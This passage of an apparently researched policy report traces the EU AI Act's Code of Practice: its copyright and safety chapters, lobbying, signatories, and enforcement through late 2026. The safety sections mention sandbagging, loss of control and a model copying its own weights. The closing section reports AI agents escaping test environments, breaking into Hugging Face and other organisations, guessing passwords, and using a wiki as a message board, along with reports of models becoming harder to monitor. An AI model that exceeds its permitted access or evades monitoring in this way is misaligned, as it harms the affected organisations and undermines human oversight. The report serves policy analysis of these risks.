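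Dati did not mention the template, in which the Commission had not followed the advice of her ministry's advisers on page addresses. She also said that any use of a protected work required permission and payment, which is hard to reconcile with the text-and-data-mining exception. Meanwhile, France was organising talks about payment between its cultural sector and AI developers, with conclusions due in November.

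Technology companies complained throughout the drafting that the Code went beyond the Act. On the day of publication, CCIA said the final version "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers" (IPWatchdog, *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions*, 2025). The claim that the Code goes beyond the Act is weak for most of the copyright chapter, because the Act itself requires a copyright policy and respect for opt-outs. The Act does not mention infringing outputs, but a policy for complying with copyright law can reasonably cover them. The companies had a better case on search results, which neither the Act nor the text-and-data-mining exception mentions, but the Code only makes a recommendation there.

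Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, objected to the copyright rules themselves. Its 2025 paper *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* argues that developers cannot negotiate with millions of website owners, and that for many small publishers a deal would cost more than the licence was worth. Leaving their domains out of the summary therefore made economic sense, but Bruegel also feared that training data would become more biased against smaller languages and cultures. It favoured letting AI models learn from anything they could lawfully access and controlling only their outputs.

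The point about transaction costs is convincing for a personal blog but less so for a songwriter, whose collecting society can negotiate for thousands of members. Bruegel replied that collective licensing only moves the problem to an intermediary, which still has to work out whose songs the model used and what they were worth. That would be a reason to demand more information from developers. Bruegel also overstated the Code's passage on search results by calling it an instruction.

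Bruegel claimed that a "subtle weakening of copyright enforcement" had enabled most major developers to sign the Code. If so, rightsholders' losses had helped to secure commitments on safety. STM's remark in June that the copyright text and the template might influence who signs lends the claim some support. But Bruegel's main example of weakening was the short list of domains in the template, which applies to companies whether or not they sign the Code. Several commitments in the copyright chapter had also become stricter since the third draft. The deletion of the rule on third-party datasets fits Bruegel's explanation better, although rightsholders had criticised that rule too.

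Bruegel considered copyright the costly part of the Code. It considered safety the easy part because the most advanced models could already "run regular safety and security checks" themselves. This is a poor argument for treating the safety rules as a formality, because a model's report on its own safety cannot replace the outside testing that safety organisations had been demanding since 2022.

### What safety researchers can use

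The Commission said the template should benefit researchers, among others, by letting them study the risks and harms associated with a model's training data. A few of the answers could help with this. A company must state when it last collected training data and whether it has continued training the model on newer data. Researchers need this information to judge test results, because a model may score well on questions it saw in training. They can also search any named public dataset for the test questions, or for instructions on making pathogens.

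A company must also name any general-purpose models on the market whose output it used as training data. A model trained this way may pick up faults from the older one, so researchers who find a fault in one model would know which others to check for it.

The template leaves out most of what safety advocates would want to know. Companies don't have to disclose the proportions in which they mixed their data, how they selected data to make a model more capable, or which behaviour they rewarded during training. The template has a section on removing illegal content, such as terrorist material, but this usually doesn't cover scientific papers that could help somebody make a weapon, because most of them are legal. The template was never meant to cover test results or safeguards, which belong in the documentation that companies give the AI Office.

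The published summaries have been less informative than the template allows. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), researchers at Trinity College Dublin and Mozilla, found only five by January 2026, including a Microsoft document that the company had not labelled as a summary. None came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Their paper, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, scored each summary on up to 242 points. The best, for the Swiss model Apertus, received 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 received 33% and 25%. Microsoft had answered a question about using public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

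A company can score highly by filling in the template well, even if readers learn little from it. For example, the image company Bria AI scored 95% for usefulness with a model trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little information.

More summaries appeared when enforcement began in August 2026. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template explicitly calls for them. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl without saying which version they had used. The archive is updated regularly, so researchers looking for test questions and newspapers looking for their articles cannot tell which version to search.

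By December 2026 the same group had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that lacked one. In AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, it gave its best grades to small open developers such as France's Pleias. It gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a D+ each for usefulness, so safety researchers have so far learned least about the models whose risks most concern them.

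## The final safety chapter and who signed what

The Code's chapter on safety and security covers test results and safeguards, which the training-data summary leaves out. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) expands the four short duties in Article 55 into ten commitments over 40 pages. The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and most of the information it requires goes to the AI Office, not to the public.

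### From framework to release

A signatory first writes a safety and security framework describing how it will find, measure and reduce severe risks. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. It then sends the AI Office an unredacted copy.

The framework centers on risk tiers. For biological weapons, a company might place a model that can explain published research in a lower tier and one that can guide a novice through the laboratory work in a higher tier. The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not reached. The company must describe the safeguards each tier requires and estimate when one of its models will reach the next tier.

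During training, the company runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance. Before release, it carries out a full assessment in four steps:

1. It identifies the systemic risks and writes scenarios of how each could cause harm.
2. It analyses each risk by gathering outside information, testing the model, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable under its own criteria, leaving a safety margin for misleading tests and safeguards that might fail.
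4. If the risks are not acceptable, it holds the model back, adds safeguards and starts again.

The testers must try to bring out everything the model can do. They have to match the skills of the people likely to misuse it, and guard against "sandbagging", in which a model detects a test and deliberately does badly. In the biological example, asking the finished chatbot for a recipe and recording its refusal would not be enough, because an attacker might find a way around it.

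A company may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Neither the Act nor the chapter sets a limit on the risk, so each company sets its own and justifies it to the AI Office. This does constrain companies, because one that wants to relax its limit just before a launch must record and explain the change. But a company that starts with a generous limit could follow the whole procedure and still release a dangerous model. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) credits the Code with extensive measures against misuse, but warns that giving companies so much discretion could dilute the constraints.

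In its report to the AI Office, the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgement. It must also supply all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The report is due by the time of release, but a company acting in good faith can send the full version up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim one, so the public may get the model before the AI Office sees the complete evidence.

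The chapter also covers who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. One way to comply is to have a board committee oversee that risk and to assign its monitoring to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development.

If something goes wrong, the company must send the authorities a first report within a fixed time of learning that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
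- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

### The compulsory risks

Every signatory must assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model helps somebody carry out an attack or cause an accident.
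- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

A signatory must also look for other systemic risks, using a list of examples that includes major accidents, discrimination, threats to privacy and democracy, and the concentration of power. The third draft had listed such risks only for "potential consideration". The change partly addresses the complaint negotiators made in March that assessing risks to fundamental rights had become voluntary. A company must now consider discrimination, but it may still conclude that the risk from its model is not systemic.

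Torchio and Goodger (2025) welcomed this change in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a European Policy Centre brief, but overstated it. They wrote that the final version no longer distinguishes between systemic risks, but it still lists the four compulsory ones separately.

The creators who in February had described AI's impact on them as a systemic risk gained little from the final safety chapter. Its examples of risks include economic security but not creative work or copyright.

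### When outsiders must test a model

Besides running their own tests, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk before release, with two exceptions.

The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, and the company must have no other reason to think it more dangerous. The earlier model need not have gone through the full assessment if it was on the market before the chapter appeared. A company could use this exception for a cheaper version of an existing model but would struggle to use it for a new flagship. Torchio and Goodger expected outside testing to become the norm for new models because companies want each release to be better than the last.

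The second exception applies if the company searches early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and cannot appoint any. It must then treat the missing test as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Under the second draft, a company in this position could rely on its own staff.

The evaluators need enough time, computing power and access to the model, including versions with few safeguards where appropriate. The chapter suggests that 20 business days is enough for most tests. But the company chooses the evaluators, and it does not have to follow their advice. It only has to tell the AI Office whether and how their findings influenced its decision.

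After release, the company must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* praised the requirement for outside evaluation for addressing longstanding concerns about the companies. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares these conditions with the practices of eight developers, including Meta and three Chinese companies that had not signed the Code. Safety organisations had wanted compulsory outside testing since 2022. The Act left it out, but the Code includes much of what they wanted, for companies that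 chose to sign.

### What changed after the third draft

Peukert, Castets-Renard and the eleven other experts had presented a third draft with 16 safety commitments. The final chapter has ten, partly because Samwald and colleagues merged several. They also removed detail. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2025) found that the safety section had become much shorter and relied more on general principles, while some copyright duties had become firmer.

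*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) is an unsigned company paper that the German economy ministry received on 8 April, according to Germany's official register of lobbying (Lobbyregister, 2025). The register updated this record in the same second as its entry for Microsoft's German subsidiary (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025), so the paper is probably Microsoft's. The same record includes a February paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (2025). The table compares the requests in both papers with the result.

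| | Third draft | Company's request | Final chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | Required unless the model is sufficiently safe | Make it optional | Required, with two exceptions |
| Early assessment of each model's risks and the company's plans | Due four weeks after notification | Delete it | Deleted; the company reviews its general framework at least once a year |
| Harmful manipulation | Compulsory risk | Make it optional | Compulsory risk |
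| Near misses | Track and report | Make it voluntary | Report if connected to a serious incident |
| Protection against theft | At least level 3 on a scale by the research organisation RAND | Allow more flexibility | Company sets its own goal, which must cover defined attackers |
| Whistleblowers | Commitment not to retaliate | None in these papers | Non-retaliation is one example of a healthy risk culture |

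Most of the changes the company won concerned paperwork. It argued that an assessment four weeks after notification would usually come before training had finished, and would therefore give a misleading picture of the model. This was a reasonable argument against relying on the early assessment, but a weaker one against having it, because a regulator can use an early forecast to spot risks while there is still time to change the model's training.

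The new wording on theft weakens the requirements less than it appears to. A company's security goal must cover at least insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. This resembles the well-resourced, non-state attackers that the third draft was meant to address. However, the final text no longer commits companies to higher RAND levels, and they may replace the listed security measures with others that achieve the same purpose.

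Whistleblowers lost more in the final Code. Torchio and Goodger wrote that it had removed their protection, which is almost right. Not retaliating against workers who inform the AI Office had been a specific promise, but the final text lists it as one of several signs of a good company culture. EU law on whistleblowing still applies, but the Code adds little to it. It is not known who asked for this change.

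The papers do not prove that Microsoft caused the changes it had requested. Other companies and industry associations wanted similar things. Twelve European digital associations called the third draft "encouraging" but insufficient and complained about its reporting duties, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The chairs may also have agreed with some of the criticism, but they did not accept all of it, since outside evaluation and manipulation stayed in the Code.

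### The companies' case and the safety verdicts

The companies' best legal argument was against compulsory outside testing. Article 55 does not require it, and the April paper pointed out that recital 114 allows internal or external testing. The paper also repeated the familiar complaint that evaluators were few, and added that nobody had established reliable standards for judging their work. On this view, compulsory outside testing would use up scarce safety staff without a clear benefit.

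The think tank interface's *Position Statement* (2025) took the opposite view in March, when the question was still "fiercely contested", arguing that strict outside assessments were vital to the integrity of the companies' own safety work. The final compromise addresses the shortage of evaluators by making an exception for companies that search for one and fail to find one. It deals less well with the legal objection, although a company that considers the requirement excessive can decline to sign the chapter and show that it meets Article 55 in another way.

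Industry groups were fairly satisfied with the rest of the chapter. Bitkom, the German digital association, welcomed its focus on results instead of specific methods. BSA (2025), which represents software companies including Microsoft, praised the Code's greater flexibility and closer fit with the Act. Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, noted that even the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, had acknowledged that the Code largely matched industry's best practices. If so, careful companies would have to change little to follow the chapter, but it would make those practices harder for them to drop under commercial pressure.

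Safety advocates were more positive about the safety chapter than rightsholders were about the copyright chapter. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos of the non-profit SaferAI called the safety chapter's lists of dangerous capabilities and tendencies "pretty state-of-the-art". Uuk, who worked for the Future of Life Institute, and Caroli, a former adviser to Benifei in Parliament, still defended the Code, although they thought it was substantially weaker than earlier versions.

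Torchio and Goodger, who had consulted experts from the Future of Life Institute and Pour Demain, called the Code an "acceptable compromise". They worried mainly that a company could develop a dangerous model and use it internally before the AI Office received a full report. They were right about the report, but wrong that the Code has no safeguards during development. It requires tests and safeguards throughout a model's life, though for most of the period before release, only the company knows the results.

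The public will learn even less, because companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information. AI Frontiers welcomed this requirement.

### The campaign for a pause

While the experts were finishing the text, the US government and many companies tried to weaken or delay the rules as a whole. In April, the US administration sent the Commission a formal diplomatic protest. According to Bertuzzi (2025), the administration asked the EU to pause the AI Act, or at least to make the Code more flexible, protect trade secrets better and clarify how the Code related to EU copyright law. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025) reported that several European governments also received the protest.

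In late May, the news service MLex reported that the Commission was considering a pause. Torchio and Goodger write that the Commission had considered one only if the technical standards ran into problems. But the report encouraged speculation, and letters from European businesses followed.

On 30 June, 33 start-up founders and investors complained that companies "cannot comply with rules that don't yet exist in workable form". On 3 July, the heads of 46 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the duties on high-risk AI and general-purpose models. Arthur Mensch of Mistral signed the second letter, though Caroli and Uuk recall him saying three months earlier that regulation was not Europe's problem.

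The founders had a point, because the Code was two months late and the legal duties were only weeks away. But a two-year pause would have been out of proportion to that delay. Companies had known since 2024 what the Act required and when, the Code was an optional way to comply, and the Commission could not impose fines for another year. A pause would also have suspended the copyright duties along with the frontier-risk provisions.

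Lewis Silkin's *AI regulation update* (2025) reported that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier ruled out both a pause and a grace period. But the AI Office then promised signatories a lenient first year, which gave them some extra time.

In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), Paul Nemitz, a recently retired senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society worried more about concessions in the text than about a formal delay. They wrote that a few American companies had received private meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the Code. In their view, the Commission had made the companies' signatures the measure of success, which let them demand changes by threatening not to sign.

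Other accounts support part of this. Caroli and Uuk found the provider-only workshops understandable, because the companies would have to apply the rules, but noted that civil society did not get the same treatment. Experts in the working groups told Torchio and Goodger that the Commission had become less open around the time of the third draft. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that in April Regnier denied any favouritism and said all participants had used "the same channels", which is hard to reconcile with workshops reserved for providers.

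Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the Commission needed the signatures less than it thought, because it could formally approve a strict Code without them, and companies that didn't sign would still have to show that their own methods worked equally well. This was legally sound, but acting on it would have required the Commission to accept a public conflict with Washington. They also predicted that American courts might treat a refusal to follow the Code as negligence. That prediction was speculative, because an American judge would not have to adopt a voluntary European standard.

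Not every civil society group shared the complaint about favouritism, as Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) describes. Some praised the process as open but found it too fast and technical to follow. CAIDP, a digital-policy centre that took part in the copyright working group and two of the safety groups, criticised the third draft for moving away from transparency and fundamental rights. Its participation shows that an organisation with enough staff could follow both copyright and safety.

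The replies to this campaign show little sign of an alliance between rightsholders and safety organisations. Nemitz and Oueslati did not mention copyright, although their argument about signatures applied equally to it. Caroli and Uuk did, writing that companies' published frameworks most needed improvement on transparency and copyright, and that any provider could meet these duties. This was useful support from a safety advocate, but no rightsholder group co-wrote the article. Caroli and Uuk also mentioned a warning from EU lawmakers and a statement by a coalition of civil society organisations, but did not list the signatories, so rightsholders and safety organisations may have signed one of those texts together.

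### Who signed, and why

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed all three chapters, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta had not signed at all, and neither had DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other major Chinese developer.

The number of signatures is a poor measure of support for the safety chapter, because several signatories, such as Pleias and Bria AI, make smaller models that the chapter probably doesn't cover. The leading American developers matter far more, and all of them except Meta accepted the chapter.

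Anthropic said the Code promoted transparency, safety and accountability. Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* said the final text came closer to Europe's economic goals than the first version had, but that the Act and the Code might still slow the development of AI in Europe. Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* quotes Google's specific concerns, including "departures from EU copyright law" and steps that slow approvals. Google therefore objected to both the copyright and safety rules but signed every chapter. Mistral also signed every chapter, despite Mensch's support for a pause.

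In February, five months before the final text existed, Meta threatened not to sign. In July its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, confirmed that it would not. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote in a statement quoted by News From The States. He complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went far beyond the Act, but did not single out copyright.

Meta still had duties under the Act after refusing to sign the Code. But it had not promised to use outside evaluators or meet the Code's reporting deadlines, and the AI Office would have to judge its methods individually.

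xAI said that it supported AI safety, but called the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts of the rules harmful to innovation. It must now show by other means that it meets the Act's copyright and transparency duties.

### Did copyright help or hurt the safety chapter?

Splitting the Code into chapters may have protected the safety rules from the dispute over copyright. The best evidence comes from only one company, xAI, which accepted the safety chapter but rejected the copyright chapter. If the Commission had offered a single text, xAI might have refused all of it, or it might have signed under pressure, as Google did despite its objections. Meta could also have signed only the safety chapter, but it signed none of the Code.

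The separation also did not stop companies from pressing for changes to both chapters at once. The February paper, probably Microsoft's, attacked the copyright checks, the security measures and access for outside evaluators, all within two pages. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* (2025), an industry paper whose author is unknown, listed copyright checks and compulsory outside risk assessments together under the heading "Scope Creep".

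Between March and July the safety chapter lost detail while several copyright commitments became stricter. No known document links the two changes, and the companies had asked for lighter rules on both subjects. The cuts to the safety chapter also match specific complaints about its paperwork, so they can be explained without assuming a trade in the rightsholders' favour.

Copyright may instead have discouraged companies from signing the Code. It clearly contributed to xAI's refusal of the copyright chapter. The case is weaker for Meta, which was facing litigation over its use of pirated books and may well have disliked making new promises about training data, but Kaplan's stated objections were broader. If copyright had been the only obstacle, Meta could have signed just the safety chapter, as xAI did.

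Some of the copyright text may have made signing easier. BSA welcomed the Code's reference to the text-and-data-mining exception. Bitkom thought the treatment of third-party datasets improved legal certainty, though it disliked the paperwork on rightsholders' complaints. One developer certainly signed only part of the Code because of copyright, but none is known to have rejected the safety chapter for that reason.

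## Enforcement and the renewed copyright campaign, August 2025 to December 2026

In July 2025 the heads of 46 European companies had asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act's duties on high-risk AI and general-purpose models. A year later they got a shorter delay for high-risk AI and none for the models.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk AI. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the new dates. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and rules for high-risk AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The amendment also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people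 without their consent.

The duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, so legislators could only have suspended them or delayed their enforcement. They did neither, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 as planned.

Practical differences probably explain much of this. Makers of high-risk systems were still waiting for technical standards, while model providers already had the Code of Practice and the template for training-data summaries. The high-risk rules also depend on national authorities, whereas the AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models. By March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025. Calling the model rules unworkable would also have been awkward after Google, OpenAI and Mistral had signed the Code, which explains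 how to follow them.

The copyright duties and the frontier-risk provisions are in the same chapter of the Act, so leaving its timetable alone protected both.

### Parliament's resolution on copyright

Rightsholders had by then got most of what they could from the AI Act, which required disclosure but not payment. Their campaign moved to copyright law itself. On 10 March 2026 Parliament adopted a resolution, European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), that took up many of their demands. It does not bind anyone, because only the Commission can propose EU legislation. Parliament asked for:

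- an itemised list of the protected works used to train a model, and detailed records of what crawlers collect;
- a legal presumption that a provider has used a work, if the provider has not met these transparency requirements;
- EU copyright law to apply to every model sold in the EU, wherever the training took place;
- a way to pay rightsholders immediately for past uses;
- a central register of opt-outs, run by the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO);
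- press publishers' express consent before a chatbot uses their articles to answer questions.

The itemised list would overturn the compromise in the Commission's template, which asks for the largest datasets and the top domains. Parliament declared that information about which works a company used is not a trade secret, but elsewhere it told the Commission to take trade secrets into account, so the argument France started in January 2024 would continue.

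Parliament answered that argument with a plan similar to France's earlier idea of a third party between companies and creators. Companies could give the details to the EUIPO, which would tell rightsholders when a model had used their work. Unlike the intermediary France reportedly had in mind, the EUIPO would see the sources and could check whether companies were complying. A novelist would learn much more from this than from a list of domains. Safety researchers would gain less, because the details would go to the EUIPO and might leave out text written by other AI models.

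The presumption of use would probably help a small publisher even more. Currently, a publisher that sues has to show that its articles were in data it cannot see. Under Parliament's plan, a company that had not been open about its data would have to prove that the articles were not there, and if it lost, it would also pay the publisher's reasonable legal costs. Developers could avoid the presumption by disclosing their data. They could object that it is hard to prove that articles are absent from trillions of words, though they can search their own records.

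Parliament's demand about foreign training is the most far-reaching. Recital 106 of the AI Act already says that companies should follow European standards for training done abroad, but it has little legal force. Parliament wanted to bar models from the EU market if their developers had not observed EU copyright law. This could keep a frontier model out of Europe because of how its developer had obtained the data, regardless of how safe the model was.

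Parliament did not propose abolishing the opt-out for training, and it was less critical of the Code than the 40 organisations that had rejected it in July 2025. It welcomed the copyright chapter's "direction of travel", noted remaining shortcomings and asked the AI Office to enforce the chapter robustly.

The resolution also uses another term familiar from AI safety. Parliament wrote that AI content displacing human creation "poses an existential risk to European society and democracy", by which it meant the loss of human culture and the blurring of truth and falsehood, not human extinction. Creators had similarly called their situation a "systemic risk" in 2025. Parliament added that the AI Act would be incomplete without robust copyright protection, but it made no request about testing models for dangerous capabilities.

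### A French bill and Mistral's levy

A bill in the French Senate would create a similar presumption of use. EU culture ministers debated AI and copyright in May.

Mistral proposed a different bargain, in which AI companies would pay a levy in return for protection from liability. Some creators, such as songwriters, could be paid without suing or proving that a model had been trained on their work. Developers would know their costs in advance, which matters more to a company of Mistral's size than to Google.

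But she would lose most of her power to refuse, and a large publisher might expect to earn more by negotiating alone. In its resolution, Parliament opposed any system that would give providers a "global licence" for training in exchange for a flat-rate payment. It wanted rightsholders to remain free to decide whether to license their works and at what price.

A levy could also reduce rightsholders' need for a public summary of training data. They have wanted disclosure largely so that they can enforce opt-outs, negotiate and sue. If they could no longer sue, they would need the information mainly to divide the levy money, and a confidential report to collecting societies might be enough for that. Researchers who rely on public summaries could then lose their most powerful allies in seeking disclosure.

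### The Advocate General's opinion

In his opinion of 3 November 2026 on Like Company's case against Google, Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court of Justice not to answer the questions about training. A presumption like the one Parliament wanted might have compensated for the publisher's lack of evidence, but it would not have made training an "online use" of a press publication.

Szpunar discussed the training questions anyway, in case the judges found this useful. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (Szpunar, 2026), he takes the view that training involves copying protected works in the legal sense, so developers need permission or an exception. He also concludes that the text-and-data-mining exception generally allows developers to use protected works to train a large language model, according to the Spanish version of the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release,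 *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

He also rejected the main argument for reading the exception more narrowly. Under the "three-step test", an exception to copyright must cover a special case, not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and not unreasonably harm its owner. Remmelt Ellen had relied on the last two conditions in 2023. Szpunar concluded that training satisfies all three.

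This weakens the position of rightsholders who deny that the exception covers AI, but it makes opt-outs more important. If training involves copying and depends on Article 4, a company that ignores a valid opt-out has no exception to rely on. The AI Act's requirement that companies have a policy for respecting opt-outs would then protect a right that publishers could enforce in court. Rightsholders who want payment without having to opt out would need a new law, which partly explains their interest in Parliament's resolution.

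The opinion also discusses whether EU copyright law can protect against training done outside the EU. The question matters because Parliament has demanded that EU law apply wherever training took place, but the case is unlikely to settle it. Szpunar placed it among the hypothetical matters, on which he said he would sometimes give only a provisional view, and the judges will not answer it if they follow his advice.

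He thought the Court should instead focus on the chatbot's answers. Gemini can retrieve web pages while it answers a question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Under Szpunar's approach, Gemini may report the facts in an article such as Like Company's piece about bringing dolphins to Lake Balaton, because a press publisher has no monopoly on news. Google could infringe the publisher's rights if the answer recognisably reuses so much of the article's wording or presentation that readers no longer need the original, or if the chatbot gets around a paywall.

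Google would be responsible for such infringements if they were inherent in its business model, or if it had not taken credible and effective measures against them. This may matter more to news publishers, who fear losing visitors to chatbots, than a ruling on training. It does little for illustrators or novelists, because only press publishers hold the right at issue.

In *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company*, on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, Quintais called the opinion thoughtful and the Hungarian court's questions poorly drafted. Szpunar himself wrote that the court was "evidently lost in the AI landscape". The European Copyright Society, whose opinion on the case Quintais had helped draft, had urged the judges not to draw broad conclusions from such uncertain facts. Schrepel counted 34 assumptions about the market in Szpunar's reasoning, 18 of them without a source.

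The opinion does not bind the Court. The judges began deliberating only after Szpunar delivered it, and they do not appear to have issued a judgment by early December 2026. Hungarian courts have referred two more cases on generative AI and copyright, so the Court may get another chance to rule on training.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office can enforce the AI Act's disclosure duties whatever the Court decides about copyright, so it did not have to wait for a ruling. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the four articles that give the Commission its powers over model providers.

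| Article | What the Commission can do | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests since August 2026 |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or have others evaluate it, and demand access | None |
| 93 | Order a provider to comply or reduce risks; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None, though a spokesman raised the possibility of a recall |
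| 101 | Impose fines | None |

The Commission normally holds a structured dialogue with the provider before it orders measures under Article 93. The provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. The Commission can also fine a provider for false, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, had found its supervision very cooperative until then. He writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the "Simple request for information" was less simple than its title suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

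Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen described two sets of questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In one set, the Commission required more than 30 companies to explain how they complied with EU copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

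The safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen asked how they prevented people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, how they dealt with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitored a model after release. Several of these questions closely follow the Code's safety chapter, including its commitments on outside testing.

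More companies received questions about copyright than about safety, but this does not show that the AI Office prioritized copyright. Far more companies make general-purpose models than make models with systemic risk, and an official can see within minutes whether a summary is missing. Virkkunen also said some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

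The number of summaries the AI Accountability Lab had found roughly doubled between August and December. The copyright requests may have had some effect, though new models and a longer search could account for part of the increase.

The AI Office also opened three channels for reporting breaches. Anyone can submit a complaint about a suspected breach that falls within the AI Office's exclusive powers. Companies that build on a model can report a provider that has not met its duties on documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity. A confidential tool lets people who work with a provider report its breaches, which may make up for some of the protection that whistleblowers lost in the final Code.

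A publisher could use the complaint tool to report that a developer has no copyright policy or has published an empty summary, but it could not expect the AI Office to find out whether the developer copied a particular article, because Recital 108 rules out work-by-work checks. No copyright complaint made through the tool is publicly known.

### The agents that broke into other systems

The AI Office's new powers took effect during a series of incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) left their testing environments. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing passwords.

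These were close to the risks that safety organisations had worked to keep on the Code's compulsory list, especially loss of control and cyber offence. They also tested the Code's reporting rules. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post.

The record on two other incidents was worse or less clear. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but its spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when. According to Cornelißen, OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly.

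On 11 September, researchers published details of a May incident involving OpenAI agents and RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed the report the Act required (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Commission could not yet impose fines when the incident took place, but the duty to report already applied.

The Commission's language became much sharper. On the day the researchers published their findings, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had meanwhile gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

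The formal steps were more modest. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen confirmed in Dublin, without naming the companies, that the AI Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring.

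In November, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had asked both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It had also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises these questions. Four months after the Hugging Face attack, the Commission was still collecting facts and had announced no order or fine.

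### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

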